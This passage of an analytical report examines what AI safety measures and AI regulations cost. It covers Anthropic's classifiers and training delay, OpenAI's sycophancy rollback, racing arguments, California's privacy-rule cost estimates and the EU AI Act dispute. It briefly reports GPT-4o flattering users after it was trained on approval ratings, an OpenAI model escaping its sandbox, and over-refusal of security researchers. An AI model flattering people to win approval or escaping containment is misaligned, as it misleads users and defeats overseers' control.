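The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduces the extra computing by checking most traffic with a simple detector that reads signals inside the model while it works on the answer. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger filter. Anthropic put the extra computing at about 1% and the refusal rate on live traffic at 0.05%. The paper also reports a fortyfold saving, but that is relative to a more compute-intensive filter the team built along the way, so it can't be applied to the original 23.7% overhead. For the developer with the $1 billion bill, the added cost falls from $237 million to about $10 million.

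The measured cost fell from 23.7% to about 1% in a year, so a single figure may not stay accurate for long. The fall also suggests that Anthropic treated the first figure as a problem to solve. In early 2025, one could reasonably have argued that filters were too expensive for cheap, heavily used models, but that argument was out of date within a year.

### One model under two names

A lower average refusal rate does not help customers whose normal work looks dangerous. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2.

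Giving some users a version with weaker safeguards can be worthwhile, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose safeguards wrongly refuse 0.1% of ordinary requests and 20% of requests from security researchers, who account for 0.5% of traffic. The researchers then receive about half of all wrongful refusals. Letting them use another version would roughly halve the total without weakening the safeguards for anyone else. A developer who knew only the average refusal rate could not identify this solution, because the average doesn't show which users the model refuses.

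The arrangement has its own drawbacks. Anthropic has to check applicants, approved users may have to wait, and an independent researcher without an organisation may not qualify. The release is evidence that Anthropic took over-refusal seriously enough to design its products around it, but not that Anthropic based the decision on a particular number. Fear of liability for an attack carried out with the unrestricted version would also be a reason to vet its users.

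### ChatGPT's flattery

OpenAI's handling of flattery in 2025 is the clearest case of a developer admitting that it followed the wrong figure. On April 25 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

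Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, so it was weighing good results against a few people's unease. It wrote that it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

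Keeping the old version was the safer choice, and its apparent cost was the user approval that OpenAI would give up. The approval ratings partly overstated that cost. OpenAI said that one cause of the flattery was a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give a thumbs-up to an answer because it flatters them. A model trained to win approval will do well in a trial that measures approval, whether or not it has become more useful. Google used the same kind of rating in its watermark test, but the ratings were less likely to mislead there because a watermark has no obvious way to make an answer more flattering.

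Favourable user data explain the launch but not the withdrawal. Within days, users' complaints had made the problem public and embarrassing, so OpenAI's reputation was at stake as well as its users' welfare. The company later said it would treat such behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the numbers looked good.

In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times reported that in October an executive told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The 5% is a growth target and does not measure how many users the safety changes had driven away. By then OpenAI also faced a lawsuit from the parents of a teenage user who had killed himself, which gave it a financial reason to keep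 the model cautious even if that made it less popular.

### DALL·E 2 and its rivals

Leike's comparison of DALL·E 2 with its less restricted and more widely used rivals includes no measured cost or recorded decision, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* calls it "only correlation". People could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers for free, while DALL·E 2 had a waiting list for its first months. Either of these differences could have produced much of the gap in use even if the safeguards had been identical.

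OpenAI could have measured the cost by giving a random group of users looser safeguards and comparing how often they and other users came back. This would be irresponsible for some safeguards, since users could do serious harm without them at full strength, but the risk would be small for others, such as a filter that mistakenly blocks harmless medical pictures.

### Which cases become public

The public record is skewed because companies choose which figures to publish, and a developer that finds a high cost and drops the safety measure has little reason to tell anybody. Google published its Gemini experiment, which found no cost, in a scientific journal. OpenAI's survey, which suggested a high cost, became public through a newspaper's sources. Anthropic published its 23.7% figure after it had built filters it considered fit for use.

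If a developer publishes cost figures only for the safety measures it adopts, the published average can be far too low. Suppose it tests 20 measures, ten that cost 1% and ten that cost 20%, and adopts only those that cost 1%. An outsider would see an average cost of 1%, when the average for all 20 was 10.5%. The outsider would also see none of the rejected measures, and might conclude that cost never stops adoption.

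News coverage is biased in the other direction. Journalists wrote about ChatGPT's flattery because the update went badly. If OpenAI had overruled its expert testers on ten other occasions and nothing had gone wrong, few people would have heard about it. The case is good evidence that favourable user data can outweigh safety concerns at a leading developer, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

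Researchers outside the companies have less reason to hide a high cost, but they seldom have a product to decide about. Most academic estimates lead at most to a recommendation, as when Tice and colleagues recommended that developers consider alignment pretraining. For a better record, developers would need to write down the expected cost and the highest cost they would accept before they test a measure, and publish both with their decision, even if they reject the measure.

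## How do companies use safety costs in arguments about rivals and pace?

AI companies cite safety costs mainly to argue for rules that bind everyone. They argue that a developer that takes on these costs alone falls behind its rivals, and that a country that slows down alone falls behind China, so every developer should have to take them on. Most of these claims include no number. Those that do usually give the cost in weeks or months, and nobody has published a conversion into money.

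### Does a developer that pays alone fall behind?

The fullest list of examples comes from Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that in October 2026 Amodei named nine decisions that made AI safer but cost the company commercially. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February, for instance, but until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them, because stronger safeguards were not ready. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The wait lasted about four months, but Amodei did not quantify the "chunk" or the lost revenue. Amodei also said rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. Anthropic could estimate the resulting lost sales from its own records, but Amodei gave no figure.

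A developer can lose part of its lead without falling behind. In November, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to ABC News. The offering doesn't show that the nine decisions were cheap, since the company might have been worth even more without them. But it is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that a developer can't stay competitive if it pays for safety and its rivals don't.

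Amodei's "race to the top" strategy assumes that rivals will copy good practices, partly because they compete for the same staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals do sometimes copy quickly. In September, Amodei committed to giving independent evaluators roughly the access an employee has. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. But hosting a few evaluators costs much less than holding back a model, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy an expensive measure.

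Companies' record on expensive safety measures is mixed. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused frontier training in August, before Anthropic announced its own delay but after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment used for testing. In September, Altman told staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A training pause may cost a company in that position less than usual, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. Google DeepMind showed less sign of slowing. The day before Anthropic announced its delay, it credited AI self-improvement for a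 leap in its Gemini models.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the learned parameters that a thief could copy and run. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

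Anthropic also moved staff to safety work, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Dozens of technical staff had already left teams such as pretraining and reinforcement learning to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following them. Amodei said the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but without knowing how serious the issues were, nobody can tell how much the fixes improved safety.

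Amodei described two other delays in the same essay, which are easy to confuse with the six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited internal use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Amodei called these delays "costly" but did not say how long they lasted or what they cost. They may well have cost more than the six weeks, because they held back finished models that customers or staff could have used immediately.

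Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month gap. The delay also looks larger when research is faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks of progress now equals about twelve weeks of progress then.

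But researchers can keep improving their methods during a six-week delay to pretraining and use those improvements when training starts. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model built by the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. This is an estimate of the delay's safety benefit and does not directly measure lost sales. Still, if the delay barely slows Anthropic's research, the company probably loses less of its lead than "six weeks" suggests.

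Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic about what its schedule would have been without the pause. A commenter called Archimedes, replying to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. If so, much of the pause would not count as a delay. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the schedule from before the decision.

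### Why the share price does not measure the cost

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This rise is not evidence that the delay cost nothing or that investors were willing to pay for safety.

The shares closed up $14.57, or 15.9%, at $106.45, more than double their opening gain. They had also been volatile before the announcement. The company had been public for less than two weeks, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that the shares had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. Within days they had recovered by more than 10% to close at $91.88 on Friday, before investors had heard of any delay.

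Nolan reported weekend rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed and some experts doubted. Investors could first trade on both the rumours and the essay when markets opened on Monday. Besides the delay, the essay included a proposal for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too. Investors might have welcomed that law while disliking the delay.

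Even without other news, a share price responds to the difference between an announcement and what investors expected. Suppose investors thought no delay and a 16-week delay costing $16 billion were equally likely. The share price would already reflect an expected loss of $8 billion. News of a six-week delay would then raise the company's value by $2 billion, even though the delay would cost $6 billion.

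The price also combines the cost of the delay with its benefits to shareholders, such as a lower risk of a ruinous accident, and it leaves out the effect on customers who wait longer for a better model. A useful estimate of the delay's cost would start with the revenue Anthropic expected from the new model in its first six weeks and subtract what customers would spend on Anthropic's older models meanwhile. Anthropic has published neither figure.

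### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei also proposed a legal limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

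Unlike the pretraining delay, this wait lets the developer sell the new model immediately, so it need not lose sales at first. The loss comes later, because research on the next model goes more slowly without the new one's help. In a passage quoted in Reece's *Today's AI safety posts* (2026), Amodei conceded that 14 days was much shorter than the proposal called for, but argued that the wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on its successor and give researchers time to study it.

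Lifland estimated how much each wait would delay AI progress if developers kept to it throughout the takeoff period. The 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The second milestone is delayed more because the waits after each new model add up. Lifland described all these figures as medians of wide distributions, and those for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. By these estimates, the 14-day wait would slow dangerous progress much more than the six-week pretraining delay, although the 14-day wait received less attention.

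Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait by itself, while Amodei is asking for a common rule of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long. The Straits Times attributed the gap to investors' pressure for new models. That would fit the argument that companies hesitate to bear the burden of safety work alone, and formal models of racing would predict it too. But the 14 days show what Anthropic was willing to do, which may differ from what it could have managed. Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might grow. If Anthropic published how much research it lost during the first 14-day wait, that figure would be a better guide to the effect of a 90-day wait than any argument so far.

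### What safety policies say about rivals

Frontier developers publish policies that set out which safeguards they will require as their models become more dangerous. Some let the company change its requirements in response to what rivals do.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

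The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm when the same dangerous help is available elsewhere, while its cost stays the same. This holds for users who can easily switch to the rival's model, but it is weaker when that model is harder to obtain or less capable at the dangerous task. OpenAI must stay stricter than the rival, but it could still lower its standard towards that of the least careful developer.

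Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready, with an exception resembling OpenAI's. The revised policy lists the measures Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do, and separately recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The policy still provides for a delay when Anthropic has a significant lead and considers the risk of catastrophe high.

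In both policies, a rival's conduct or position triggers the exception, and neither policy specifies a loss of revenue or market share at which the company would weaken a safeguard. One advantage is that an inflated cost estimate can't trigger the exception by itself. But a company can appeal to competition without showing that a safeguard has cost it anything.

The usual defence of such clauses is that a careful developer makes the world safer by staying in the race. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, gave an illustrative example. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when anyone else does, stopping alone would be a bad bet for Anthropic. This argument assumes that Anthropic's participation does not change the race. Suppose Anthropic wins half the time, so that the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%. If the other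 developers would slow down without Anthropic, and this raised their chance from 60% to 72%, stopping would be slightly better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this objection without the numbers, arguing that a company racing to set an example also pushes others to race. The defence depends on how strong that effect is, which nobody has measured.

### Would a slower America lose to China?

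The same argument applies to countries. Amodei opposes a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) quotes President Trump, who wrote more broadly, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Trump's statement doesn't indicate how much the United States could slow down and still win.

Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and the history of Mythos allows a rough check of that figure. Anthropic had Mythos in February, and in October it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That is a gap of about eight months on one skill, which fits Amodei's range.

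If the lead is 6 to 12 months, some of that time could go to safety work. Lifland's estimates suggest that the 60-to-90-day wait would use up two months of the lead (17% to 33%) by the time AI research was fully automated, and 3.5 to 5 months (29% to 83%) by the later milestone. So the China argument is weak against Anthropic's 14-day wait, reasonable against a long wait if the lead is only six months, and strong against a unilateral pause of several years.

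Those fractions hold only if China's progress continues at the same speed. It could slow if distillation, the practice of training on the answers of other models, became harder, because Chinese developers learn partly by distilling US models. RogerDearnaley suggested that US companies had already made this harder and that Chinese companies were starting to fall behind as a result. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chip exports and supports three bills to that end. Success on either front would lengthen the US lead and leave more time for safety work. The theft of a model's weights could eliminate that lead overnight, which is a good reason to count Anthropic's security work as protecting the lead as well as using up part of it.

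Lifland accepts that the lead is short, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than any plausible lead. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China refused, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He and Amodei therefore disagree mostly about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk "very small", but he doesn't estimate how many months those choices would take, so readers can't tell whether the lead is long enough.

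### Should everyone have to pay?

Support for a binding rule now extends well beyond Anthropic. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had earlier asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, according to *DW11's Shortform* (2026).

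The companies agree less on which limits to impose. Amodei is open to capping the computing power used for AI research, but prefers to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up, because that rewards developers for improving safety. Lifland prefers the cap. Even if the blocking rule applied to everyone, it would burden a developer that was already ahead on safety the least, which is how Anthropic sees itself.

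Enforcement matters just as much. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that independent monitoring can't work like banking regulation without the threat of serious government penalties. He also notes that Amodei's concern did not extend to delaying Anthropic's share offering. That is a fair point about priorities, but it doesn't weaken the case for a common rule, because pressure from shareholders, if anything, increases a company's need for an outside rule.

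### The charge of raising rivals' costs

Critics suspect that leading companies favour costly rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford. Regulation often imposes costs that are the same for firms of any size. If testing a model cost $20 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.2% of it, while one with $100 million would pay 20%. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points to the timing of the warnings, which came as cheaper Chinese models with downloadable weights were reducing the large US companies' commercial advantage.

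Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that the concern about safety is genuine, but argues that a slowdown would also give the leading developers time to deal with business problems created by the rapid improvement of their models. This argument is harder to dismiss than one that requires somebody to be lying. Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the suspicion about Amodei, saying that he seems to feel a real obligation to warn people. But someone who sincerely feels that obligation can still prefer the rule that suits his company.

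The details of the proposals are better evidence than anyone's sincerity of whether they mainly protect the company making them. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes the mandatory testing that Amodei proposed in June 2026, which would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power. Small developers below the threshold would have no testing costs. The waiting period would fall even more clearly on the leaders, because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. A company six months behind could keep using its best model for research while Anthropic waited, and would catch up. Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and wants federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas. A company looking mainly for protection would be more likely to ask for weaker liability and tighter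 limits on state law.

These features don't answer the charge for every proposal. A challenger just above the threshold would face the same fixed costs as Anthropic with far less revenue, and if the threshold stayed the same as training runs grew, it would gradually cover more small companies. The charge is therefore plausible for testing and auditing but weak for the waiting period. Testing it would require an estimate of compliance costs for a developer just above the threshold, as a share of its revenue. Whether a rule benefits Anthropic doesn't settle whether it is worth its cost to the public.

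## How are the costs of AI rules estimated and disputed?

Governments usually estimate the compliance cost of a rule by working out how many hours of work it adds for each firm, then multiplying by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. Many of these inputs are educated guesses. Disputes over the cost of AI rules have mostly been about how many firms or AI systems a rule covers, and how much of the work firms would have done anyway.

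### Hours, wages and firms

California's rule on privacy risk assessments is a good example because the state published its calculations. In 2024 the state's privacy regulator proposed that businesses assess the risks to consumers before activities such as selling personal data or letting software decide who gets a loan. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) spoke to people in the industry and estimated that the rule would add 120 hours of work per firm in the first year. They valued each hour at $56.40, the average of the hourly wages for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61).

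120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per firm

$6,768 × 52,326 firms ≈ $354 million

The 52,326 firms are all the businesses that California's privacy law covers, and some of them would not use data in a way that requires an assessment. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024), the regulator that proposed the rule, called the $354 million an upper bound. Behnke and colleagues also calculated the cost if the rule applied to only 25% or 50% of the firms, and averaged those two results with the $354 million to get their main estimate of $207 million. They gave no evidence that any of the three shares was more likely than the others.

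The 120 hours already include a business-as-usual adjustment. A full risk assessment typically occupies several employees for months. But Behnke and colleagues reasoned that existing laws already required firms to know what they used personal data for and to consider the harm it might do, so they counted only the added work of organising and recording this information. If a full assessment took 500 hours and a firm already did 380 of them, the assessment would cost $28,200 but the rule would add only $6,768. Quoting the first number as the cost of the rule would overstate it about fourfold.

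This adjustment assumes that firms already obey existing laws. A firm that had ignored them would have to do all 500 hours of work once the new rule required it to file paperwork. The official method attributes only 120 of those hours to the new rule and the other 380 to the old laws. This is reasonable for judging the new rule, but the firm would still have to budget for all 500 hours.

### A $3.5 billion package

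The risk assessments were the cheapest part of a larger package, which Behnke and colleagues estimated would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year. Yearly cybersecurity audits accounted for about $2.05 billion, rules on automated decisions for $835 million, and updates to existing privacy rules for $369 million. The automated-decision rules required businesses to tell consumers when they used software for important decisions and, with some exceptions, to let them opt out. To estimate the cost of these rules, the team assumed that each firm would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. They based the hours on their own reading of the rules and on what experts had told them about the other parts of the package.

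About 59% of the estimated $3.5 billion first-year cost was for cybersecurity audits, but critics of the AI provisions used the whole figure. *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), a letter from 18 members of the California Legislature who objected mainly to the California Privacy Protection Agency regulating AI, cites the $3.5 billion and adds "ongoing costs of $1.0 billion annually for the next 10 years". But the $1.0 billion is a ten-year average that already includes the first year. The California Chamber of Commerce's campaign page, *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*, attributes a ten-year cost of $14 billion to the agency's own study, although the agency's total was $9.7 billion. Adding $3.5 billion to ten years at $1.0 billion gives $13.5 billion, so the Chamber probably counted the first year twice.

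The legislators also cited an estimate of 98,000 lost jobs. That number came from a model of California's whole economy, in which the $3.5 billion cost reduces investment by $31 billion in the first year. The same model predicted 241,000 extra jobs by 2036, which the legislators did not mention in their letter. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally accepted the agency's method, but asked it to explain why investment would first fall by 5.5% and later rise by nearly 36%. Both job figures depend on these investment projections, so neither deserves much weight.

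The Chamber commissioned two consultants, Genest and Williams, to review the estimate. In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (2024), they concluded that the official cost was much too low, and some of their criticisms are sound. Behnke and colleagues had counted only wages, not payroll taxes, health insurance or pensions. Genest and Williams put these and overtime at 30% or more of wages, which would add over $1 billion to the first-year cost. They also pointed out that when a consumer opts out of an automated decision, a person has to make it instead. Behnke and colleagues had simply set ongoing costs at 15% to 30% of the first year's.

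Genest and Williams also objected that the estimate left out businesses based outside California. Those businesses would have to comply too, so their costs belong in a total for all firms but not in one for Californian firms. They did not calculate their own total, and wrote only that the missing items could add billions.

Their best finding was an error in the estimated benefits, which came from preventing cybercrime. Behnke and colleagues had divided the total past growth in losses by the number of years, then compounded the result into the future. For example, losses from business email fraud grew about 4.6-fold between 2016 and 2023. The official method gave annual growth of 44.77%, which would have meant a 13-fold rise over the same period. The correct rate is 24.29%. With corrected rates, projected cybercrime losses in 2036 fall from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

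If the agency's other assumptions stay the same, that correction cuts the benefit in 2036 from $66.3 billion to about $5.8 billion. This is still far more than the official cost for that year, about $0.5 billion, so the error alone doesn't support Genest and Williams's conclusion that the package would cause a net loss. That conclusion also depends on their other objections, such as the lack of good evidence that audits and assessments would reduce cybercrime losses by the assumed 12.6%.

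### How the cost fell to $1.2 billion

In May 2025 the agency's board voted unanimously to narrow the package. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) reported that the state estimated the cost of the revised rules at $1.2 billion. National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported a first-year saving of about $2.25 billion, or 64%. Part of that saving came from postponing costs and part from counting them differently, so the requirements themselves were not reduced by 64%.

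The first-year cost of the rules on automated decisions did fall, from $834 million to $143 million, according to CalMatters' *California regulator weakens AI rules, giving Big Tech more leeway* (2025). The narrower rules apply only when software makes a significant decision, for example about housing or health care, without human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) estimates that 5,233 firms will have to comply, 10% of the firms covered by the privacy law.

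At the original average cost of $27,342 per firm, 5,233 firms would pay $143 million, so the entire reduction came from the lower number of firms. The agency based the 10% share on its "knowledge and expertise". If the true share is 20%, this part will cost twice as much.

For the cybersecurity audits, the agency estimated that lighter requirements would save 25% of the hours. It also changed the baseline by applying a 30% discount to every firm, on the grounds that existing law already requires reasonable security. Originally, it had applied that discount only to firms that already used a recognised security framework to check their systems. This change alone would lower the original audit estimate by about $530 million without reducing any firm's work.

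The agency also phased in the audits. The largest firms must finish their first by April 2028 and the smallest by April 2030, which moves much of the cost out of the first year. The ten-year total fell by 50%, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. This is a better measure than the 64% of how much lighter the rules became, although it still includes the effect of the change of baseline. Automated decisions account for only 9% of the new total.

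The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the initial cost for a typical business at between $6,058 and $65,312. Nobody can yet compare these forecasts with the full costs of compliance. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), but businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

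### Lobbying or the cost figure?

The timing suggests that the cost estimate alone did not make the agency weaken its rules. The agency had the $3.5 billion estimate by August 2024. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, it had also considered and rejected weaker automated-decision rules that would have cost $286 million to $1.1 billion. It formally proposed the full package in November. Just over five months later, the board backed a version of the automated-decision rules costing $143 million, although the estimated cost per firm had not changed.

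The political and legal pressure had changed. The 18 legislators wrote in February 2025, objecting first that the agency had no legal authority over AI. In April, Bloomberg Law's *California Privacy Agency Cuts Back AI Rules Amid Tech Pressure* (2025) quoted board member Alastair Mactaggart warning that "we will be sued repeatedly and by many parties". Two leaders who, according to CalMatters, were seen as pro-consumer had also left the agency.

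Governor Gavin Newsom used both arguments. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* quotes his letter to the board, in which he warned of "substantial costs" and urged the agency not to go beyond its mandate. The board had told its staff to narrow the rules before the letter arrived, so the letter can't have caused that decision. But Newsom also wrote that his office had been raising the matter with staff for a year, which might have influenced the decision.

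The choice of cuts also suggests that saving businesses money was not the board's main aim. It made the deepest cuts to the automated-decision rules, where critics disputed its authority, rather than to the audits, which made up most of the cost. However, the privacy law itself requires annual audits, so the board had less freedom to cut those. Legal and political pressure probably determined what the board cut, while the $3.5 billion estimate gave its critics an official number to quote. The record doesn't show what the board would have done if the estimate had been $1 billion.

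### Europe's €31 billion

Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the cost of the EU's AI Act at €31 billion over five years. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published this well-known estimate soon after the European Commission proposed the law. Mueller drew on a study that another think tank, CEPS, had carried out with two partners for the Commission. The study team rejected Mueller's estimate in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

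The study had estimated a compliance cost of 17% for an AI system that the law classed as high-risk, if its developer did not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS thought that Mueller had probably multiplied this 17% by the highest forecast of all AI investment from 2021 to 2025. The €31 billion implies a forecast of about €182 billion. The study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and that correction alone removes nine-tenths of the cost:

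€182 billion × 17% ≈ €31 billion

€182 billion × 10% × 17% ≈ €3.1 billion

The Commission expected 5% to 15% of systems to be high-risk, which gives a range of about €1.6 billion to €4.7 billion. The business-as-usual adjustment lowers the estimate further because developers already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking their systems' accuracy. If they already did 40% of the work, the €3.1 billion would fall to about €1.9 billion.

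CEPS was right on both points, but €3 billion isn't a firm estimate either. The 10% is the share of AI systems that are high-risk, but the calculation should use their share of investment. If a high-risk system costs twice as much to build as an ordinary one, those 10% account for about 18% of investment, which raises the cost to €5.6 billion. CEPS acknowledged that researchers could reasonably dispute its 10% figure and its estimates of compliance costs.

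The two think tanks also disagreed about small businesses. CEPS quotes Mueller's paper as saying that a small firm could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. The study had put the cost of setting up a quality management system (a firm's procedures for checking its own work) at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. The top figure plus one year's maintenance is about €400,000, so Mueller's number is a fair upper limit for a firm without such a system, but too high for a firm that already has one or for a firm's second product.

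### The cost for a large general-purpose model

The 2021 dispute was about uses of AI such as assessing students. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) instead estimated the cost for developers of large general-purpose models. It used a European Parliament draft, the strictest version then under negotiation, and counted only work that the draft would add, which excluded, for instance, training models to avoid harmful speech, because developers already did that.

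The analysis assumed that a model trained with 10^24 computing operations, the smallest size it considered, would need five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries, costing €362,500. It added €101,162 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, for a total of about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. The share falls to 0.07% for a model trained with 100 times as much computing, because compliance would cost about €1.4 million while the investment would be nearly €2 billion. For GPT-4, the compliance cost was 0.22% of an investment of €457 million.

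These percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips and other hardware, which a developer can reuse. If the cost of GPT-4's hardware were split equally among four models, the share for GPT-4 would rise to about 0.7%, which is still small. The analysis also assumed generous salaries and staffing, so it probably did not greatly underestimate the cost of the paperwork.

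The Future Society's analysis left out the cost of delay, which could be much larger than the cost of compliance. If a developer needs a 10% annual return on its €457 million investment, each week of waiting costs about €0.9 million, nearly as much as the entire €1.0 million compliance cost for GPT-4. The analysis assumed that internal evaluation would take three to five months, so its conclusion that compliance costs are "negligible" holds only if developers can do most of that work without postponing a release. The Future Society was also arguing for stricter rules, so it had as much reason to want a low figure as the California Chamber had to want a high one.

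### The 5,000 hours and the chatbots

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models and owners of the largest computing clusters to report to it every quarter. According to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), the bureau estimated that this would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies and that between zero and 15 companies would have to report. That would average 333 hours per company if 15 reported, or 1,000 if five did.

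Trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, chief executive of the cryptocurrency payments company Pundi X, who estimated that each company would pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. That is what 5,000 hours would cost at $114 to $163 an hour, so Wan may have applied the industry-wide total to a single firm.

Official estimates of paperwork can be far too low or far too high. Rinehart cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates, which found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. As an alternative, Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with the federal rule and with two parts of the original California package. The table shows their estimates for the first year.

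| Rule | Official hours per firm | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| California risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| California automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Six of the nine estimates, all from Claude and Grok, are clearly above the official ones. Rinehart took the results as a sign that agencies may systematically underestimate compliance costs. He also called all the estimates "heroic", and they are weak evidence because none of the chatbots had records of what a firm had spent. The chatbots probably learned from overlapping text, including law firms' warnings and industry complaints, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent surveys. The estimates weren't close either, since Claude's figure for the federal rule was four times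 ChatGPT's.

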